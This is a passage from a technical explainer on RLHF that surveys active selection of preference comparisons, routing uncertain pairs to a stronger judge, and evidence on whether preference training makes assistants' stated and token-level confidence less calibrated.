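With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a single reward model brings the gold score back to zero at a distance of about 7.4, while four stages over the same distance would give a score of about 5.1. These scores are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. They also rely on the formula at short distances, where Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold. Coste and colleagues didn't collect new comparisons during training, so their experiments don't show whether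 ensembles would still help a developer who does.

New comparisons can reveal an error that every reward model in an ensemble shares. For example, once half of an assistant's answers are lists, raters can compare lists with ordinary paragraphs, and the next reward model no longer has to extrapolate. But new labels can't correct errors that raters share, such as mistaking a confident tone for accuracy.

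## Experiments that use uncertainty to choose what feedback to request

Each comparison takes a rater's time, but in ordinary RLHF developers choose pairs largely without considering how much the reward model would learn from them. If the model can estimate its own uncertainty, developers can use that estimate to choose the pairs that would improve it most, which is called active learning. Researchers have reported in several experiments that this reduces the number of labels needed, in one case by nine-tenths. But the experiments usually used another model in place of a human rater, and in one direct test choosing pairs at random worked just as well.

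### Why a predicted 50 percent is not enough

A developer learns little by asking a rater to compare two responses when the reward model already predicts the choice correctly. If the model gives a friendly list of career tips a 98 percent chance of beating a rude one-line reply, the rater will almost certainly pick the list, and the model will barely change. A predicted preference near 50 percent can reflect either an even split among raters or a lack of data, so developers can't tell from that prediction alone whether the pair is worth asking about.

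Suppose five reward models trained on the same data predict the chance that a rater prefers the first answer in each of two pairs. One pair is the long and short answers about gold and silver necklaces, and the other is two answers about maritime insurance.

| Pair | Five predictions | Average | Average after one vote for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necklaces | 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% | 50% | 50.04% |
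| Maritime insurance | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50% | 66% |

The last column is calculated by weighting the five models equally before the vote, then giving more weight to those that assigned the result a higher probability. The necklace vote changes almost nothing, because the models all predict that tastes will differ. The insurance vote is useful because the models make conflicting predictions about it. A rule based only on the average prediction would rate the two pairs as equally worth asking about.

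Information gain separates the two cases. If $p_m$ is the prediction of model $m$, $\bar p$ the average of the $M$ predictions, and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ the uncertainty of a vote in bits, the expected gain from asking is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the vote. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, the part that would remain even if the developer knew which model was right. The difference is the epistemic uncertainty, which is 0.26 bits for the insurance pair and 0.0006 bits for the necklaces.

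*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also warns that selecting by entropy can produce questions that are hard for people to answer, whereas information gain favours questions they can answer with more certainty. The survey adds that questions in a batch should differ from one another. Ten nearly identical insurance pairs could all have a high expected gain, but after the first few votes the rest would add little.

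### A selection algorithm step by step

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared several ways of choosing pairs. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes a random index as an extra input. Each value of the index gives a slightly different version of the reward model, so drawing several values works like consulting an ensemble. One of their algorithms, infomax, works as follows:

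1. Draw 32 prompts at random and have a small language model, Gemini Nano, write 100 answers to each.
2. Draw $M$ index values and score every answer with each of the $M$ versions of the reward model.
3. For every pair of answers $i$ and $j$ to the same prompt, calculate the chance $p_m(i,j)$ that a rater prefers $i$ under version $m$.
4. Give each pair a score that measures how much these predictions vary, and send the highest-scoring pair for each prompt to the rater.
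5. Add the 32 votes to the data, update the reward model and start again.

The score in step 4 is the variance of the predictions:

$$v(i,j) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(i,j)-\bar p(i,j)\big)^2$$

It is 0.1 for the insurance pair in the earlier example and 0.00025 for the necklaces, so infomax would select the insurance pair.

Infomax can still waste votes on answers that nobody would want. Suppose half the versions of the reward model score answers A, B, C and D at 3, 2.5, 1 and −3, and the other half score them at 2.5, 3, −3 and 1. The predicted chance that A beats B is 62 or 38 percent, depending on the version, while the chance that C beats D is 98 or 2 percent. Infomax therefore selects C and D, although every version ranks both below A and B.

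Double Thompson sampling avoids this. It draws one version of the reward model and selects the answer that version scores highest, then does the same with a second version. If the two answers are the same, it draws again, and if they still match after a fixed number of tries, it picks the second answer at random. In the example, it would select A and B, the only answers that might be best.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the learned scores with best-of-$n$ sampling, estimating how often the selected answer would beat an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer votes to reach high win rates than the usual practice of comparing two randomly generated answers. It also needed fewer than both infomax and the best method they found that used a single reward score with no uncertainty estimate, so both the uncertainty estimate and the way the algorithm used it mattered.

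These experiments used a reward model in place of human raters. The researchers built it on the larger Gemini Pro and trained it on Anthropic's public comparisons. It chose between answers at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it was inconsistent on close pairs, as people are. But it had one fixed set of scores, and its choices were not affected by fatigue. It also judged the final answers, so a selection method that quickly learned its errors would have looked successful.

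### Reported savings and who supplied the votes

Some of the same Google DeepMind researchers make the largest claim. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. They expect a thousandfold gain at larger scale, where their algorithm would need 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. This extrapolates from the reported comparison to 50 times as many labels for their algorithm and 5,000 times as many for offline RLHF.

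The measured tenfold gain can't be attributed to active selection alone. The algorithm also updates the assistant and the reward model continually as votes arrive, and adds a small positive "nudge" to each reward signal. Asghari and colleagues credit the nudge, the model of reward uncertainty and the choice of informative pairs together for the gain. In their abstract, they call the votes "choice data" without specifying whether people or a simulator supplied them, so the figure can't be counted as a reduction in human labels.

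Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose prompts as well as answers. For each candidate answer, they estimate an upper and a lower bound on the chance that it beats a typical answer from the starting model. They use dropout to find these bounds. A prompt's score is

$$\alpha(x) = \max_a \overline{f}(x,a) - \max_a \underline{f}(x,a)$$

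where $\overline{f}$ and $\underline{f}$ are the upper and lower bounds for answer $a$. If one answer's bounds are 70 and 75 percent and another's are 10 and 50 percent, the score is only 0.05, because the poorly understood answer can't be the best one. If its upper bound were 90 percent, the score would be 0.20. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring prompts in a large batch and pairs the answer with the highest upper bound with a random answer from the starting model. It then trains the assistant on the resulting labels with DPO.

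In the revised version of their paper, Mehta and colleagues report tests on models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, using tasks that ranged from helpful dialogue to writing haiku. They state that their methods improved performance by over 13 percent relative to the baselines when labels were limited. With online selection, the advantage over uniformly random selection appeared mainly later in training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the results. The researchers describe these results as somewhat noisy because they could do only a few repeated runs.

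Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) reported smaller gains in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. They used a Bayesian last layer to choose which pairs to label for a reward model with 70 million parameters. Another reward model, PairRM, provided the labels. With 1,400 labels, accuracy on new pairs averaged 56.1 percent for random selection and 57.7 to 59.7 percent for five versions of their method. Accuracy with random selection varied by about 2 percentage points across three runs.

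With 3,500 labels, the best version reached 63.5 percent and random selection reached 54.9 percent, but each figure comes from a single run. The best version paired a promising answer with another strong one, without specifically selecting for uncertain comparisons. The version that chose the most uncertain opponent scored 58.7 percent. Double Thompson sampling also did better by concentrating on answers that might be best. In both studies, uncertainty seems most useful when it concerns which answer the assistant should give.

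Active selection may reduce the number of labels needed by less with real raters than with simulated ones, because it can change how reliable the labels are. In OpenAI's summary project, raters agreed less often on hard comparisons than on easy ones. Suppose active selection moved raters from pairs with 85 percent agreement to pairs with 65 percent, and all their disagreements were random slips. By the formula given earlier for flipped labels, developers would need 2.3 times as many labels on the harder pairs to learn the same amount. Active selection would be worthwhile only if it otherwise reduced the number of labels needed by more than that factor. A simulated Bradley–Terry rater reproduces the noise on pairs of similar quality, but not the errors people make because an answer is long, technical or hard to check.

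### When random selection does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the assistant keeps writing new answers during training and a judge labels some of them. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback. Three reward models and models in the GPT-5 family provided the labels.

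Active selection did not consistently improve win rates over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random selection for the smallest model. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern assistant's own answers are already varied and relevant enough that a random sample of them makes strong training data.

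But their selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the assistant's answers have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap between the two answers' DPO scores. Neither step targets the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem can have high entropy because there are many ways to write one. A large score gap means the assistant in training already implicitly prefers one answer, so the vote will only confirm that preference unless it is wrong. The study is therefore good evidence against this rule, but weaker evidence against methods such as double Thompson sampling. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method and no very large models.

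Active selection did help models keep their accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning tests. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness labels from a safety reward model, its average accuracy on these tests fell by 9.6 points with random selection but stayed almost unchanged with active selection. The drop under random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, which suggests that accuracy collapsed in a few runs but not in others. This protection was much weaker for the other models, and it didn't produce higher win rates.

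The twentyfold increase in time also matters less if people supply the labels. Selection can easily take longer than labeling when a fast reward model supplies them, but an expert might need ten minutes per pair. A developer might then accept the extra computing time, provided that selection reduces the number of pairs the expert has to label.

The evidence from reasoning problems is mixed. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with several active selection rules on mathematics. One model began with 23.5 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. After four rounds of training, it reached 34.6 percent with random pairs and 39.4 percent with a rule that combined entropy and the certainty of the predicted preference. On the harder MATH problems, however, random selection scored highest after the first round, at 11.4 percent.

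### Sending uncertain pairs to a better judge

A developer can let the reward model judge most pairs and send the uncertain ones to a more reliable judge, instead of choosing which pairs to label. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1 as the more reliable judge. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. It is more accurate than an ordinary reward model on difficult pairs, but too slow to judge every pair during reinforcement learning.

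Their reward model takes two answers together and predicts the difference in their scores, which avoids the arbitrary zero point of separate scores. A Bayesian last layer estimates the uncertainty $u$ for each pair. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair. Otherwise, the reward model's prediction is used. The researchers deliberately ignore how close the prediction is to 50 percent, because a prediction near 50 percent may reflect disagreement among people, which even an excellent judge can't resolve.

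The reward model was trained on 6,766 human comparisons from HelpSteer2, and the routing was tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench includes pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. In the control condition, the same number of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1 but were chosen at random.

| Test | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
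|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without routing, accuracy was 87.3 percent on RewardBench and 68.0 percent on RM-Bench. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 92.3 and 88.1 percent. On RewardBench, the router achieved most of that improvement with fewer than half the calls.

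Comparing the methods at equal numbers of judge calls slightly overstates the benefit of selecting pairs by uncertainty, because uncertain pairs take the judge longer. In about 540 seconds, the judge could evaluate 24.1 percent of RewardBench pairs selected by uncertainty or 42.5 percent selected at random. Accuracy was 90.6 percent with uncertainty and 89.1 percent at random, an advantage of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 points at equal numbers of calls.

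Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from questions with checkable answers. At the highest routing rate, accuracy rose by 24 points on both mathematics and code, but by only 6 on chat and 1.5 on safety. A reasoning model can work out whether a program is correct, but more reasoning doesn't determine how much detail someone wants in an answer.

The effect on an assistant was modest. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts with a method similar to GRPO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1 percent without routing, 29.8 percent when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18 percent of pairs, and 28.5 percent when it judged a similar share chosen at random. With two smaller random shares, the win rates were 26.5 and 27.7 percent, both lower than without routing. Extra verdicts from a better judge shouldn't normally make the assistant worse, so differences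 of one or two points may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

These experiments test dividing the work between two models. The researchers suggest that a router could also send uncertain pairs to people, and developers could add the new labels to the reward model's training data. In their experiments, the verdicts only guided the assistant's training, so the reward model did not improve.

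*CoAct* divides the labelling between an outside labeller, called an oracle, and the assistant itself. The assistant solves each problem several times, then pairs a solution that has the most common final answer with one that has the least common and labels the first as better. The oracle checks the pairs where even the most common answer appears in few of the solutions. It also checks some consistent answers to problems unlike any it has already checked, since a model can make the same mistake every time. The remaining pairs keep the assistant's labels.

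After four rounds on GSM8K, this method reached 43.6 percent accuracy, compared with 39.4 percent for the best rule that relied on oracle labels alone. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to mix the two sources. If $N_o$ labels are correct and $N_{ai}$ labels from the assistant contain random errors at rate $\epsilon$, then training on the correct labels alone leaves a shortfall in quality at least

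$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_{ai}(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

times as large as training on both. With 1,000 correct labels and 4,000 from the assistant, a fifth of them wrong, the factor is 1.56. The theorem requires errors in both directions to be equally likely, which is doubtful for a model that repeats its own mistakes. The method also needs a final answer to count. It could not easily decide which of several sympathetic replies to a career question was the most consistent. And although *CoAct* describes the oracle's work as human assessment, mathematics problems have correct answers, so the results reveal little about raters with different tastes.

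### Choosing the kind of feedback

Developers can also vary the kind of feedback they request. In *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) choose between three kinds according to how uncertain the assistant is about a task. They measure uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when the assistant gives a low probability to the words of its own answer. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to an even choice between two words at each step.

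Yu and colleagues took 30,000 prompts, divided equally among question answering, dialogue and summarising, and had the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna answer them. They sorted the prompts by perplexity into three equal groups. For the least uncertain group, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a critique, which Vicuna used to revise its answer. For the middle group, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the answer itself. For the most uncertain group, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose between two of Vicuna's answers. The researchers converted all this feedback into comparisons, always treating a revised or rewritten answer as better than the original.

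They based this assignment on a pilot study of 500 other prompts, in which they estimated the information gain from each kind of feedback. They reason that the assistant can use a critique well when it has little uncertainty about the answer. When it is very uncertain, its own attempts differ more in quality, so a choice between two of them is more informative.

GPT-4 rated the resulting assistants from 1 to 5. Vicuna scored 3.23 before this training.

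| Feedback | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques only | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Rewritten answers only | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| Preferences only | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| One kind per prompt, chosen at random | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three kinds for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| One kind per prompt, chosen by perplexity | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Choosing the kind of feedback by perplexity worked better than assigning it at random, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. It also worked better than using all three kinds for every prompt, which required three times as much feedback. Six language processing researchers compared answers to 300 test prompts. With DPO, they preferred the mixed-feedback assistant in 51.4 percent of cases and the preference-only assistant in 19.1 percent, with ties in the rest. With PPO, the figures were 33.8 and 17.9 percent.

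The reasons for the gain are less clear. Yu and colleagues tried all six ways of assigning the three kinds of feedback to the three groups, and the one they proposed scored highest. But the second-best used preferences for the least uncertain prompts and rewritten answers for the most uncertain ones, which doesn't fit the explanation well. They scored these variants with the same public reward model they had used to estimate quality in the pilot study, so the test was not fully independent. Perplexity also differs between tasks, and summaries tend to be the most uncertain. When the researchers sorted prompts by perplexity within each task, the average reward-model score under DPO fell from 1.01 to 0.85. Some of the benefit may therefore come from matching the feedback to the type of task.

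The study does not test whether the method works with inconsistent raters, because GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied all the training feedback and people judged only the finished assistants. Human critiques would vary in quality, and two people might rewrite the same answer in opposite directions, one adding detail and the other removing it. Perplexity could not reveal such disagreement, because it measures only the assistant's uncertainty about its own wording.

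## Tests of whether preference training makes assistants overconfident

The probabilities that an assistant assigns to its words can indicate how likely its answer is to be true. Critics argue that preference training makes these probabilities less reliable and makes assistants sound surer than they should. Researchers have repeatedly found that answer probabilities become less reliable during post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning, preference training and any other steps after pretraining. It is much less certain that human preferences cause this, or that the assistants' wording also becomes overconfident.

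### Measuring confidence

An assistant is well calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure confidence by the probability the model gives to each answer letter. They can also ask the assistant to state its confidence, either as a number or in a phrase such as "somewhat high". Asking works even when a developer doesn't release the probabilities, and it suits long answers, where the same claim can be worded in many ways.

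Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 20 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

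Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225.

The ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but not their direction. This assistant is overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 83.5 percent and an accuracy of 69 percent, but it is underconfident in the first group. An assistant can also have a low ECE without helping users decide which answers to check. If this one said "69 percent" every time, its ECE would be zero, but users couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

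### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later version was less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the figure showing this result.

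Post-trained models can differ greatly in how overconfident they are. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical licensing question a probability of about 96 percent, the answer was correct 93 percent of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55 percent of the time.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat to state their confidence, the stated figures were often better calibrated than the models' probabilities. So some information about uncertainty survived training, even though the probabilities no longer reflected it well.

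### Measurements on recent models

Newer open models show the same decline in the calibration of answer probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It tested the post-trained versions with both a plain prompt and the usual chat format, to check whether the format itself caused the decline. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities for all four options.

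| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised the expected calibration error by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with the plain prompt. In all three families, the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one after post-training, so post-training may harm calibration less in the much larger assistants that most people use.

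Stated confidence was also worse after post-training. The ECE of stated percentages averaged 0.39 for the pretrained models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in chat format. The 0.61 is far above the 0.22 for the same models' answer probabilities, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. However, the two studies don't settle which measure is better for an answer the assistant has chosen itself, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately, including those the model would never have picked. A model that gave 90 percent for every option would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test, because only a quarter of the options are correct. The probabilities of the four letters have to add up to 100 percent, which limits how wrong they can be.

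Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that an assistant's stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. It was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's own message than when the identical answer was in the user's message. Presenting an assistant's answer as the user's before asking about confidence is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence. The effect could come from supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts as easily as from preference training.

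For recent closed models, figures are available only for the finished product. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the stated confidence of two small OpenAI models on labelling tasks. On a dataset about the humour of edited headlines, the ECE was 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano. On a dataset about how far a text conveys a feeling of control, it was 0.624 and 0.446, respectively. Careful people disagree on such subjective judgements, so the errors may be larger than they would be for factual questions.

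Both models' confidence was easy to correct afterwards, at least as measured by the ECE. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy cut GPT-5-mini's ECE on the headlines from 0.329 to 0.031. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50 percent confidence. The corrected confidence matched accuracy on average but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

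### Preference training compared with supervised fine-tuning

Most of these comparisons treat post-training as a single step. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closest to isolating preference training, by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. The study covers only one small model and one training recipe, but it also offers a reason to expect the pattern elsewhere.

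Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 70 percent of them and B for the rest. The loss is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 70 percent. DPO and reinforcement learning don't have this property.

The formula given earlier for the best assistant under the RLHF objective implies that training can make an assistant more accurate but overconfident. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Answer A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}$, or about 55. This raises the probability of A from 70 to 99 percent. The assistant is now right about 70 percent of the time, up from 58 percent when it chose B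 30 percent of the time, but the 99 percent probability it gives A is far higher than A's 70 percent chance of being correct.

In this example, raters make no mistakes and the reward is perfectly accurate. We should therefore expect training for the best answer to make answer probabilities less calibrated, and a decline in calibration is, on its own, poor evidence that raters reward overconfident answers. However, users rarely see these probabilities, and whether the assistant hedges depends more on what raters reward.

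### Why a confident guess can win a comparison

A preference comparison doesn't record whether the assistant knew the answer or guessed. If a guess is right, training reinforces guessing along with the answer. How much this matters depends on whether raters catch wrong guesses.

Suppose a rater who knows the truth compares a confident answer with one that admits uncertainty, and prefers the confident answer 90 percent of the time when it is right and 10 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the assistant's guesses are right with probability $p$, the rater prefers the confident answer in a fraction $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$ of comparisons, which is more than half only if $p$ is above 50 percent. The assistant would therefore learn to hedge when its guess is probably wrong.

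If raters miss half of the errors and treat those answers as correct, a wrong confident answer wins half of its comparisons, and confident answers win $0.5 + 0.4p$ overall. Even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right wins 54 percent of the time, so hedging never wins more often than confidence. The finding that raters are less likely to notice errors in assertive answers makes this case more plausible, but it doesn't establish how many errors raters miss in a commercial pipeline.

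### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards to answers that express more confidence, regardless of quality. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, one better and one worse, and added a confidence score to each, chosen at random from 0 to 3 for low confidence or from 7 to 10 for high. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score, reward models also rated the worse answer above the better one much more often than they did without the scores.

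Reward models' bias toward high confidence scores may not come directly from raters. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no prompts that ask for a confidence score, so the training data provided little evidence about how to evaluate one. The models could favor a "9" over a "2" because they generalize from raters' preference for assertive text, or from text in which higher numbers usually mean something is better.

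Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on existing comparisons with high and low confidence scores attached to both answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high}) - r(y_w,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low}) - r(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

The preferred answer $y_w$ should score higher with high confidence, and the rejected answer $y_l$ should score higher with low confidence. The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and adjusts the result:

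$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - \tfrac12)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the bare answer, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 when the assistant states 90 percent confidence and 1.4 when it states 10 percent. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90 percent confidence and 0.6 at 10 percent.

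They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. To test the confidence bias itself, they also ran PPO with the ordinary reward model on prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. PPO-M used the same prompts, so the two conditions differ only in the reward model. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when the assistants answered without reasoning first. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SciQ contains science questions.

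| Model and questions | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Llama, SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.796 | 0.816 |
| Mistral, SciQ | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
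| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.131 |

In Leng and colleagues' tests, ordinary PPO lowered Llama's calibration error on two of the three datasets and barely changed Mistral's. The Llama results therefore don't support their claim that PPO made calibration worse. Most of the overconfidence was there before PPO. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 72 to 76 percent. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence rose less, from about 93 to 94 percent. Leng and colleagues also observed an increase in confidence in a separate comparison of published models.

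The comparison between the confidence-prompt condition and PPO-M is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism, because both used the same prompts and replacing the biased reward model lowered the error in every row. So a reward model that favours confidence can make an assistant overstate its confidence, at least when training includes prompts for confidence scores. Ordinary preference training seldom includes such prompts, and the effect on everyday hedging ("I think", "I'm not certain") could be larger or smaller.

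The corrections had little effect on conversational quality. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, Llama scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. But PPO-M had a lower AUC than ordinary PPO in five of the six rows. PPO-M seems to have lowered confidence generally, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy, without teaching the assistant which of its answers are more likely to be wrong.

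### Accuracy-only grading

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue instead that assistants guess because the tests developers use to judge them reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. In their example, the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

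"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors from overconfidence. They prove that a calibrated pretrained model will make some false statements, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the assistant to say "I don't know" in those cases, but they argue that grading only for accuracy discourages this. They also credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some false statements,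 such as common misconceptions. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

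which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90 percent, a mistake costs 9 points. An assistant that is 80 percent sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, so it should decline.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

In both explanations, training rewards guessing, but the source of the reward differs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) groups benchmarks, leaderboards and reward models together as incentives to guess. The two explanations also overlap in practice, because a rater who marks down "I don't know" as unhelpful behaves much like an accuracy-only grader.

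An experiment could distinguish between raters' ignorance and test grading as causes of overconfidence by starting from one fine-tuned model and changing one source of reward at a time. If raters' ignorance is the main cause, giving raters the correct answers should make the assistant hedge more appropriately, even if the tests stay the same. If grading is the main cause, an assistant trained only on automatic checks of correctness should become just as overconfident, and giving credit for "I don't know" should reverse the effect.

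Existing evidence covers parts of this design. Leng and colleagues show that a biased reward model alone can worsen stated confidence, and the calculation with answers A and B shows that answer probabilities can be distorted even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Neither establishes how much each source contributes in a commercial assistant. An experiment on a single training run would also miss the influence of benchmarks on which training method developers keep or which version they release. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025), one of Kalai's co-authors attributes the loss of calibration in post-training to the equal treatment of errors and admissions of ignorance. That is a plausible reading of the incentives, but it doesn't rule out raters as a cause.

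### Training for calibrated confidence

If a reward can teach overconfidence, a different reward might teach calibration. PPO-C's reward is a poor model for this, because it changes in a straight line with the stated confidence. An assistant that expects its answer to be slightly better than average earns the most by claiming 100 percent. A proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For example, let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $q$ be the stated confidence, and set the reward at

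$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

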